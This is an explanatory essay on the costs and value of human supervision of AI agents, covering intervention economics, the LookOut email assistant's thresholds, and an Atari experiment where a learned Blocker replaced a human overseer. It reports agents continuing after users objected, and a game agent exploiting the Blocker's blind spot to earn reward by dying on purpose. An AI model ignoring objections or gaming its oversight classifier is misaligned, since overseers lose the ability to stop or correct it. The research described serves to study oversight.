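# Human supervision of autonomous AI, mixed-initiative systems and the efficiency cost of intervention

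## Human supervision, shared initiative and what an intervention costs

Human supervision of autonomous AI means checking, redirecting or stopping an AI system while it carries out a task on a person's behalf. These systems, called agents, choose their own series of actions, such as editing files and running tests, or clicking through an online shop and paying. People hand work to agents because agents are fast and need little attention, but supervision slows the work and requires more attention. Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI, in undersea vehicles, chemical plants and aircraft cockpits.

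An intervention is any human act that approves, corrects, redirects or stops an agent during its work. It takes both attention time and waiting time. Attention time is the minutes a person spends on the intervention, including getting back into the context. Waiting time is the minutes the agent is idle until the person responds. The two can differ greatly, since an approval that takes thirty seconds can hold up an agent for an hour if the person is at lunch.

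### One trip under four arrangements

Autonomy is how much an agent does between one human decision and the next. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy and can set it separately from its capabilities. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

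If someone asks a fully autonomous agent to book a flight, a hotel and a restaurant table for a trip starting on 4 July, the agent makes all three bookings and sends the confirmations.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot continue until a person has decided. For example, an agent booking a trip finds a flight, waits for the person to approve the date and price, then finds a hotel and waits again. Some of these stops are permission prompts, which are requests to allow one specific action, such as paying an airline. Others are checkpoints, which are planned pauses for the person to check the work so far, such as the whole itinerary before anything is paid for.

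With a human on the loop, the system continues unless the person watching stops it. For example, an agent might make a booking while the person follows its progress, or announce that it will pay in ten minutes unless someone objects. The agent doesn't need to wait for approval, but the person can't stop a mistake if they aren't paying attention.

In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine may start, take over or hand back parts of the task. For example, a person planning a trip picks a flight. The agent proposes a hotel by the airport because the flight lands at midnight. The person dislikes the idea and takes over the hotel search, then loses interest after ten minutes and hands it back.

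The effect of an agent's error depends on how a person supervises it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use commercial agents on tasks that included travel planning. In one case the agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A person in the loop who reads only the list will approve the wrong date, while a person on the loop has a few seconds to spot it. Someone who sees only the finished trip may have to redo the hotel and restaurant bookings as well as the flight. A person who had taken over the hotel search would probably have noticed the wrong date while typing.

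A person who is present can intervene meaningfully only if they have the knowledge, information, time and authority to change the outcome (European Union law has its own tests for this). Authority can fail in practice: *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, found that in 25 of 42 failed interventions, the agent carried on or escalated although the user had objected.

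Grading such arrangements goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to execute, and at the highest, the computer does everything and decides whether to tell anyone. At level five, the computer carries out an action if the person approves, while at level six it informs the person in time to stop it. The difference between these two levels is close to the modern distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading companies' in-house agents by risk, starts its history of autonomy levels with that scale and then adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues,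 which are named after the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer). These scales rank arrangements by who decides, but don't measure how each arrangement affects efficiency.

### The case for removing the person

The writer Gwern Branwen makes the economic case in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Its target is a safety proposal that Holden Karnofsky had developed: build "tool AIs" that only compute and advise, the way a map program lists routes, and leave every action to people. Branwen replies that the person then becomes the slow step. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system's decisions, the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however good the software gets. And the better the software gets, the more a firm gains by cutting the person out, to the point where it may prefer an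 AI that is worse in other respects but quicker or cheaper. Branwen grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow this down, and expects the pressure to remain. (The essay has another strand, that systems which choose their own data and experiments also learn better. That bears on how to build AI more than on how to supervise it.)

Branwen adds that the person may stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the engine's suggestions. From around 2007, by Branwen's account, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games. The warning is fair for a domain where the machine has all the relevant information, but it applies poorly to the trip, because whether a cheap hotel far from the station is a good choice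 depends on preferences that the traveller may never have written down.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for how to design software around agents, warns that excessive oversight reduces the benefit of delegating and can lower the quality of review when requests come too often or under time pressure. The decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests is usually called approval fatigue.

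### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had found a deeper problem decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with process plants where automatic control had taken over the routine work. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

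Monitoring an automated process and taking control of it are both harder than they look. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Taking over requires skills that decay without use. A practised operator can move a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, but one who has spent months watching may make it oscillate. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they recall often. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who worked by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm does not have that time. By then something unusual is already wrong, and the operator needs more skill than average. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated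 systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge also reports a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the work.

As a machine improves, its supervisors tend to become less likely to catch its errors because they get less practice. Each intervention also takes more of their attention time, since someone who has been away from the work must first work out its current state. As remedies, Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or else time on a simulator. Both cost money that isn't counted in the price of any single check.

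Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper gathers studies of people who rely heavily on AI, along with developers' own reports of losing touch with the code they must review. From this evidence, it is plausible that supervisors of agents miss more errors than they used to, but that remains an inference. One of their proposals would test it directly by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches.

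Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Branwen would predict this drift, though some of it may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. Over the same span of experience, however, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step ("in the loop") to stepping in when something goes wrong ("on the loop"). That interpretation seems right, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

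### What an unchecked error can cost

However, one missed error can do enough harm to outweigh the time and effort spent on every check. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an example from Lovable, a company whose agent builds web applications for its customers. The agent wrote an inverted login check that blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. No step between building and publishing caught the mistake, and more than 170 applications were published with it. One of them exposed the records of 18,697 users. Someone might well have found the flaw in a minute by trying to open a protected page without logging in.

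A collection of incidents is a biased sample, because it includes the disasters that a check would have prevented but not the thousands of checks that would have found nothing. Long tasks give a more general reason to expect trouble. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a mathematical model of people working with agents, points out that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task without error only 36.6% of the time, if errors are independent. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80%, a person would have to check every 22 steps. At 99.9% per step, the interval grows to 223 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows about ten times as many steps between checks, so this year's agents probably need less supervision than last year's.

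*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), which argues for human-agent teams over full autonomy, addresses the complaint that the "human in the loop" becomes the "human as a bottleneck". It accepts this for some time-critical applications, but argues that for many complex tasks a slight delay is acceptable if the success rate rises enough. High-frequency trading is time-critical, but limiting human involvement there can still lead to losses. Branwen describes the debacle at the trading firm Knight Capital as unsurprising, because firms in this business cannot stay profitable with many people in their loops, and people therefore struggle to find a fault before the losses mount.

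### When a check is worth making

Both sides are making claims about the same sum. A check is worth making when

(chance of an error) × (chance the person catches it) × (loss avoided) > cost of attention time + cost of waiting time.

Suppose, using invented numbers for the trip, that the agent gets the dates wrong in one booking in ten, the person catches eight in ten of these errors, and a wrong date takes an hour to rebook. The check then saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average. If it takes half a minute of attention and three minutes of waiting, and every minute counts the same, it is worth making. If the agent improves to one error in fifty bookings, the saving drops to about one minute and the check is no longer worth making. If the ticket is also non-refundable, so that a mistake is equivalent to losing ten hours, the saving rises to 9.6 minutes and the check is worth making again.

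A minute of delay rarely matters equally across tasks. An agent that sits idle in March while planning a July trip does almost no harm. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a model with separate penalties for notifying the person, for the person's answer, and for each period in which a task stays unfinished, with the last weighted by the task's urgency. The agents in the model lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask for it, or get on with whatever does not depend on it. The model shows that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works and little time is lost waiting. The model also assumes that the person's answer is always right, which is reasonable for a question about their own preferences but not for a review of two thousand lines of code.

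The loss an intervention avoids depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% irreversible, which suggests reserving the most demanding checks for a small minority of actions. However, Claude made those classifications, and it judged each action separately. Such a filter would handle the Lovable flaw poorly, because a line of code can be corrected afterwards even when the 18,697 records it exposed cannot be recalled.

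The inequality also leaves out the harm a person does by overruling an agent that was right. Where this happens often, as it eventually did in advanced chess, that harm should be counted against intervening.

### The limit on speed

Branwen's trading example is a case of Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing. If people still do the work that took up a share *s* of the original task time, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*s*, even if the agent does its part instantly. The limit is twofold when that share is half and tenfold when it is a tenth.

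Under Amdahl's law, speeding up a small part of a job speeds up the whole job only slightly. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on the use of AI in chip design, gives an example in which writing a candidate design takes 20% of the total time and a new tool does that part twenty times faster. The whole job then goes 1/(0.8 + 0.2/20) = 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast tool would raise that only to 1.25. The overall speedup would be larger if agents also sped up testing and debugging.

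Liang argues that the human share of the work will not shrink towards nothing as agents improve, so long as some fixed fraction of the decisions in a task is new to the agent and a person must supply the intent. Doubling the size of the task then doubles the human effort. A better agent lowers the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the task. Liang acknowledges that this conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. If an agent learned a person's wishes during the task, human effort could grow more slowly than the task, and automated tests would take over much of the checking.

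### A sixty-minute task

For example, a task might take a person 60 minutes and an agent 6. If the agent must obtain ten approvals, each with 3 minutes of waiting and 30 seconds of attention, they add 35 minutes, 30 of them spent waiting. The task then takes 41 minutes, which cuts the agent's speed-up from tenfold to about 1.5-fold.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Minutes to finish | Speed-up | Person's minutes | Tasks per person-hour, in principle |
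|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Agent, no checks | 6 | 10 | 0 | no limit from attention |
| Agent, ten approvals | 41 | 1.5 | 5 | 12 |
| Agent, ten approvals answered at once | 11 | 5.5 | 5 | 12 |
| Agent, two approvals | 13 | 4.6 | 1 | 60 |

Most of the lost time is spent waiting for the person to respond. A faster agent would hardly help, because 35 of the original 60 minutes now depend on the person, which limits the speedup to 60/35, or about 1.7-fold. It would help far more if the person answered immediately or the agent asked two questions instead of ten.

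Yet the person has spent only 5 minutes, so in an hour they could in principle see twelve such tasks through, if about eight agents ran in parallel (twelve tasks at 41 minutes each take 492 agent-minutes). With the same ten approvals, speed per task has gone up 1.5-fold and output per person twelvefold. The 1/*s* limit gives both results, because *s* includes attention and waiting when calculating the speed of one task, but only attention when calculating the output of one person.

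Much of the disagreement about supervision comes from confusing the delay in a single decision with the number of decisions completed in a given time. Branwen's trader cares about the delay, which parallel agents don't reduce. A manager with two hundred refund requests waiting cares how many get done by Friday, and may not mind that each takes 41 minutes. Liang notes a similar distinction in computing, where Gustafson's law is a counterpoint to Amdahl's because people can use extra capacity to do more work in the same time, as well as to finish a fixed job sooner.

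Twelve tasks an hour is a ceiling. It requires 120 approvals, one every thirty seconds, with no pause and no time to remember which task is which. Because the person is busy every minute, requests that arrive together must queue, and the wait will grow beyond three minutes. The actual fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once without loss of performance, will therefore be lower. How the agents share the queue also matters. In simulated cases with three or four tasks and one person, Wang and colleagues found that a policy that weighed how the tasks delayed one another cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

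## LookOut: an email assistant that weighed acting against asking

Rules for when a program should interrupt its user are older than today's agents. An influential one comes from LookOut, an assistant for email and scheduling in Microsoft Outlook that Eric Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). When someone opened a message proposing a meeting, LookOut could open the calendar at the right day and fill in an appointment. This saved the user only a few clicks and some typing, so a badly timed question could easily take more effort than the help saved.

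### Control or delegation

Researchers at the time disagreed about how much initiative software should take. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated the question publicly twice, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which people point at visible objects, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can reverse it. One example, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity, and people used sliders to narrow them down. Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and act without waiting for a command. An agent in Maes's Kasbah project could have two months to sell a second-hand CD for its owner, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9.

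Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. People can answer for what they do with a computer only if they can predict what it will do, and in an emergency they tend to switch off automation they don't understand. Maes replied that people with too much to do have to delegate, however good their tools are. Someone with a perfect interface for repairing a car engine may still want a mechanic to do it.

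By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman held fairly similar views. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes also pointed out that Shneiderman had been thinking of trained professionals with well-organised data, while she had been thinking of casual users on a chaotic web, where a bad suggestion does little harm.

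Microsoft's animated paper clip, Clippy, had meanwhile annoyed most users by offering help they didn't need, according to *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Horvitz wanted software to act unprompted without annoying people, which meant quantifying how much an interruption would bother them.

### From a message to a probability

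When the user opened a message, LookOut's text classifier estimated the probability *p* that they would want to see the calendar or schedule something. Horvitz first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If *p* was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still click its icon. If *p* was in a middle range, it asked whether the user wanted help. If *p* was high, it acted without asking.

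When LookOut went ahead, it worked out the date (in a message sent yesterday, "tomorrow" means today), opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. If it could not identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant week instead of guessing. The user then corrected the draft and saved it, so a person still checked the result even when LookOut acted. Dismissing a wrong guess took little more than closing a window.

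Horvitz also tried to make LookOut's questions easy to answer or ignore. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud, and the user could answer "yeah" or "go away" without touching the keyboard. If the user ignored it, the character waited for a time that depended on *p*, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz had monitored several users and found that they spent more time on longer messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when a message was long.

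### The threshold for acting

LookOut can act or not, and the user can want the calendar or not, which gives four outcomes. Horvitz assigns each a utility between 0 and 1, where higher is better for the user. Asking the user adds two more outcomes. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| LookOut's response | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1 | 0.2 |
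| Does nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Asks | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Doing nothing for a user who wants the calendar still scores 0.5, because they can open it themselves. Leaving aside the option to ask, the expected utilities are:

- acting: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8*p*
- doing nothing: *p* × 0.5 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − 0.5*p*

The two are equal when 1.3*p* = 0.8, so LookOut should act when *p* is above about 0.62.

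In general, let *H* be the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it (here 1 − 0.2 = 0.8), and *B* the benefit of acting when they do (1 − 0.5 = 0.5). The threshold is then

*p\** = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If harm and benefit are equal, the system should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want help. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it should act only when the chance that the user wants help is at least 90%.

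The threshold also changes with the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, and less on a large screen where it covers nothing important. Someone in a hurry loses more if the help doesn't come. If being in a hurry lowers the value of doing nothing from 0.5 to 0.2 for a user who wants the calendar, *B* rises to 0.8 and the threshold falls to 0.5.

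### Asking as a third option

A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but slower than a correct action taken straight away. With the numbers in the table, its expected utility is 0.85*p* + 0.75(1 − *p*) = 0.75 + 0.1*p*. This gives two thresholds:

- asking beats doing nothing when 0.75 + 0.1*p* > 1 − 0.5*p*, so when *p* is above about 0.42
- acting beats asking when 0.2 + 0.8*p* > 0.75 + 0.1*p*, so when *p* is above about 0.79

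Between 0.42 and 0.79, LookOut should ask. At *p* = 0.6, for example, asking is worth 0.81, doing nothing 0.70 and acting 0.68.

This range is sensitive to small changes in the utility of asking. If every question lowers utility by a further 0.1, the expected utility of asking drops to 0.65 + 0.1*p* and the range shrinks to between about 0.58 and 0.64. With a further reduction of about 0.12 instead, the range disappears and LookOut should never ask.

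If an unwanted calendar window wastes 40 seconds, its loss of 0.8 equals 40 seconds and 0.12 equals only six. A needless question, with a loss of 0.25, then wastes 12.5 seconds in the original example. If it wasted 18.5 seconds, LookOut would do better to rely on its own guess every time.

The method also needs *p* to be accurate. Half of LookOut's first training messages concerned the calendar, which is probably a much higher share than in a normal inbox. Suppose the real share is one in ten. If a classifier trained on the half-and-half mixture gives a message a probability of 0.8, the wording is four times as likely in a relevant message as in an irrelevant one. In the real inbox, the odds are 4 × 1/9, so the correct probability is only about 0.31. LookOut would open the calendar when it should have done nothing. Horvitz mentions no correction for this, though LookOut did retrain from time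 to time on its user's messages, storing a message as relevant if the user went to the calendar soon after reading it.

Users could also enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Letting them set the thresholds was sensible because most people can tell when a program interrupts them too often, even though hardly anyone knows whether to give an unwanted window a utility of 0.2 or 0.4.

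### What interruptions cost in office work

A question can delay someone by seconds or minutes, depending a lot on what it interrupts. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computers of 27 colleagues, including managers, researchers and developers, for two weeks, a total of 2,267 hours. An average user got about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour. After 41% of the email alerts, people switched to their email within 15 seconds.

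After switching to email, people took an average of 9.5 minutes to return to any of the programs they had left, because they often went on to other messages and programs. Those who had responded to the alert at once then took another 16.5 minutes to get back to where they had been in the original work. For instant messages, the two averages were 8 and 11 minutes. After 27% of alerts, people took more than two hours to return to windows they had been using just before the switch.

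The 16-minute average would be the wrong figure to use in Horvitz's formula for the time lost to a question. People did other things before returning to their task, some of them presumably useful. The standard deviation was over 27 minutes, so some very long absences raise the average. Iqbal and Horvitz also had no comparison group working without alerts, and everyone they interviewed said they habitually checked their email anyway.

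A similar problem affects the well-known figure of 23 minutes. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind*, shadowed 24 employees of an outsourcing company for more than 700 hours. The employees spent an average of 11 minutes on one piece of work before switching or being interrupted, and 57% of these stretches ended in an interruption. Gloria Mark later told Gallup that people who resumed interrupted work the same day did so after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, with about two other tasks in between. This is how long the task sat idle, so it doesn't mean that people needed 23 minutes to regain their concentration.

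*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), an experiment with a control condition, found that interruptions did not slow people down on their main task. The 48 participants played a human resources manager answering emails, and in two of the three conditions a "supervisor" kept contacting them with questions by phone or instant message. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions themselves, they finished the interrupted batches in about 20.5 minutes and the uninterrupted batch in 22.8. They made no more errors, though their replies were slightly shorter. But their stress rose from 6.9 to over 9 on a 20-point scale, and frustration and effort rose too. Mark and colleagues think people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose, but could not tell whether anyone would keep this up for a whole day. People answering routine emails also have less context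 to reconstruct after an interruption than someone halfway through tracking down a software bug.

The evidence conflicts on whether it helps to ask about the task at hand. The outsourcing employees said that interruptions about their current work could be useful, while those about something else were disruptive. In the experiment, however, people were no faster when the questions were about the topic of the emails than when they were about the company party. The kind of answer required probably matters more. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found in three experiments that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions (*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, 2008).

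LookOut's questions were only a small interruption by these standards, because the user was already reading the message and could answer with a single word. Questions are harder to justify for an agent that works in the background while its user does something else. If a question makes the user spend a minute regaining context, that loss exceeds the whole scale from 0 to 1 in the calendar example, which stands for 50 seconds. The agent would do better never to ask about a calendar entry. Asking about a non-refundable flight is worth the minute, because a mistake there would matter far more.

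### From one decision to many

Horvitz's model treats each message as a separate decision. This suits a calendar, where a wrong appointment on Tuesday doesn't affect Wednesday's, but it works badly when each step depends on earlier ones.

Suppose an agent has a five-step plan and is 90% sure that each step is what the user wants. With the utilities above, every step passes the 0.79 threshold, so the agent never asks. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the whole plan has only a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of being right. An agent that was 59% sure of a single decision would be well within the range where it should ask. One question at the start may also settle several later steps, which makes the answer more valuable. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison at every turn of a longer task, predicting the chance of success, the cost and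 the risk of a critical error for each possible action.

Separate decisions can also add up to too many interruptions. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines an assistant that notices three things at nearly the same time: a serious failure in a computer system at the user's job, a stream of messages from relatives about a school event, and hours of inactivity by the user. Each might justify an interruption on its own, but three in a row would be a failure of judgement. Ferreira proposes evaluating the whole episode, including what the assistant postponed or left alone. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments, but anyone interrupted by several programs faces this problem.

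An agent that decides by expected utility alone may also do something nobody authorised if *p* and the benefit are high enough, such as paying for a hotel because the user would very likely have agreed. LookOut avoided this because it only prepared drafts. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's comparison to agents built on language models, makes authorisation a hard condition. If it is unclear whether the agent has permission, it may ask but may not act on the outside world, however large the expected gain. This rule will sometimes produce questions that are a waste of time according to the formula, which seems reasonable when the action spends someone's money.

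### The missing comparison with the machine alone

Horvitz gave no figures for how much time LookOut saved or how it compared with versions that always acted or never acted. Shneiderman had closed the 1997 debate by pleading for this kind of evidence, from real users doing real tasks.

Later research only sometimes tested whether mixed-initiative systems work better than a person or a machine alone. Monadjemi and colleagues reviewed 36 such systems in visual analytics, where people explore data through interactive charts, and only eight of the 36 papers made that comparison experimentally. For example, Voyager and Voyager 2, which recommend charts, were tested against a fully manual tool. The most common evaluation method, used in 17 papers, was interviewing potential users, which can show whether people like a system but not whether it makes them faster or more accurate.

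The reasons people gave for building these systems show the same gap. Sixteen systems were meant to be faster than a person alone and ten to be more accurate than an AI alone, but none was meant to be faster than automation alone. The review covers only papers in one field that use the term "mixed-initiative", so other fields may have done better.

For most of those years the omission was understandable. Many of the tools could suggest a chart or a grouping of documents but could not finish an analysis, so it made sense to compare them with a person working by hand. Agents that can do the whole job change this. In the sixty-minute task described earlier, an agent that stops for ten approvals finishes in 41 minutes, much faster than a person working alone, but the same agent without any checks needs only 6. The extra 35 minutes are justified only if the approvals improve the result enough,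 which a comparison with unaided people cannot show. Monadjemi and colleagues expect that designers of shared systems will have to show what the person adds to the machine, as some studies of doctors using diagnostic AI already try to do.

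## A person blocking dangerous actions while an agent learns

When LookOut guessed wrong, the user just closed a window. Supervision takes much more work when an agent learns by trial and error and must never make certain errors, even once. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that brought more. Learning a simple video game this way can take millions of actions. A "model-free" program, which doesn't build a model of its surroundings to predict what will happen, learns to avoid a disastrous action only by trying it or something similar. To prevent even the first disaster, a person has to watch everything the program does, although almost all of it is harmless.

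Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested how much of this watching a person could pass on to a machine. Their scheme, which they tried on three Atari games, had three stages:

1. A person watched the game, slowed down so that they could keep up. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its reward.
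2. After about four and a half hours, the researchers paused the game and trained an image classifier, the "Blocker", on the record of what the person had and hadn't blocked.
3. The Blocker took over for good, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In the first stage the person was on the loop, since every action went ahead unless they blocked it. Two of the authors filled this role. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers invented some, choosing only ones that a person could avert at the last moment without being good at the game. They also tuned the Blocker to block too much rather than too little, because one missed catastrophe was worse than many needless blocks.

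| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | No oversight | Person, then Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on level 1 | Over 10,000 (0.005 deaths per frame) | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Blocking did not hold back learning, and the agent still played Pong and Space Invaders well. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with penalties for catastrophes but no blocking, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this seems to have happened because the agents forgot the penalty. Once an agent had mastered the game, it rarely made the forbidden move, so it was rarely penalized, and the probability of that move drifted between one in a billion and 30%.

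The Blocker therefore has to stay on permanently, but this takes no additional human time. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents with other designs, including one the researchers trained to seek out catastrophes.

### The failure in Road Runner

In Road Runner, agents tend to discover that dying at a precise moment makes them repeat part of level 1, where they earn more points than on level 2. The first Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight, presumably because the Blocker had little training data from that part of the screen.

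The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 frames of training data. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. That is a large reduction for 20 minutes of work, but at the new rate an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

A person watching the screen would have noticed the agent waiting in the corner. A classifier that imitates a person is weaker in this respect, because an agent that keeps trying things will sooner or later come across the classifier's blind spots, and the reward then teaches it to go back to them. (Claude Code, a coding agent, now has a classifier in a similar role.)

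### The hours of labour

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time with a simple formula:

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for one observation, *N* is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, and *ρ* is the number of observations per catastrophe. For Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120, which gives about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

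At first, the agent in Pong often attempted catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, *ρ* rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided catastrophes this well, teaching the Blocker a single line on the screen would have required a person to watch for 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is 110 days without a break or 333 eight-hour working days.

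Training an overseer thus takes more human time when the agent is more careful, because the person rarely sees anything go wrong. Bainbridge's plant operators lost their skills for much the same reason. The researchers expected harder games to require even more watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the catastrophe would be walking off a ledge, an agent of that period might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They estimated that a person would have to watch for a year or more. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years around the clock. In a 2018 summary, Saunders and colleagues called constant human readiness "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms".

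They suggested several ways to reduce the time a person must spend supervising. An agent could seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them, which lowers *ρ*. Or the person could take a break while the agent is far from danger, but this requires a system that calls the person back and never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

### Robots and their supervisors since 2017

Research on robot learning kept the human takeover but used it to speed up learning as well as to prevent damage. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes systems in which the supervisor decides when to take over, one that triggers the intervention itself when a situation looks new or risky, and later ones that store the person's corrections as training data. *UniIntervene++* itself trains a second agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person only as a backup. In *When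 to Ask for Help* (2022), the learning agent itself recognises states it cannot get out of, avoids them, and requests help if it ends up in one.

Supervision now takes far fewer person-hours, at least for some tasks. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), one operator supervised four robots and collected 600 practice runs in 6 to 7 hours, or about 40 seconds of human time per run. The 300 demonstrations that the robots started from had taken 32 person-hours, or more than six minutes each. These figures exclude the work of preparing and debugging the simulations the method also uses.

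In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2026) argue that fatigue, delays and cost limit how long a robot can train under constant human supervision, and they replace the person with automatic correction.

The corrections are also less reliable than one might expect. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned, and all of them knew how to operate robots remotely. They sensibly tended to step in when the robot stalled, but their action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. The overseers in the Atari experiments had an easier job, because they only had to enforce a rule that their own team had written.

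### Agents that ask when a situation is unfamiliar

If the agent decides when to ask a person for help, nobody has to watch the harmless steps. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when this can be safe.

In their model, the agent faces *T* situations one after another. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it throughout the job. Small risks therefore compound, like the errors in Liang's hundred-step task. The agent never learns these probabilities, since in real life people see only whether a disaster happened.

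Plaut and colleagues want an agent that, as the job gets longer, comes close to the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe while the share of steps at which it asks for help approaches zero.

The main assumption is "local generalisation", which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If the mentor brakes for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, braking is probably also right at 21 metres. Formally, borrowing the mentor's action reduces safety by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

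This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help approaches zero, there is some environment where the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into so many regions that the agent never asks about most of them, and knowing the right action in one region does not help in another. The agent has to guess in the regions it did not ask about, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate over a long job.

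The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour also belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn, meaning that the family has finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated in one place. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and checks them against the mentor at random moments, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Before acting, it also measures how far the current situation is from those in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and asks the mentor if the distance is too large. This limits how bad any one mistake can be.

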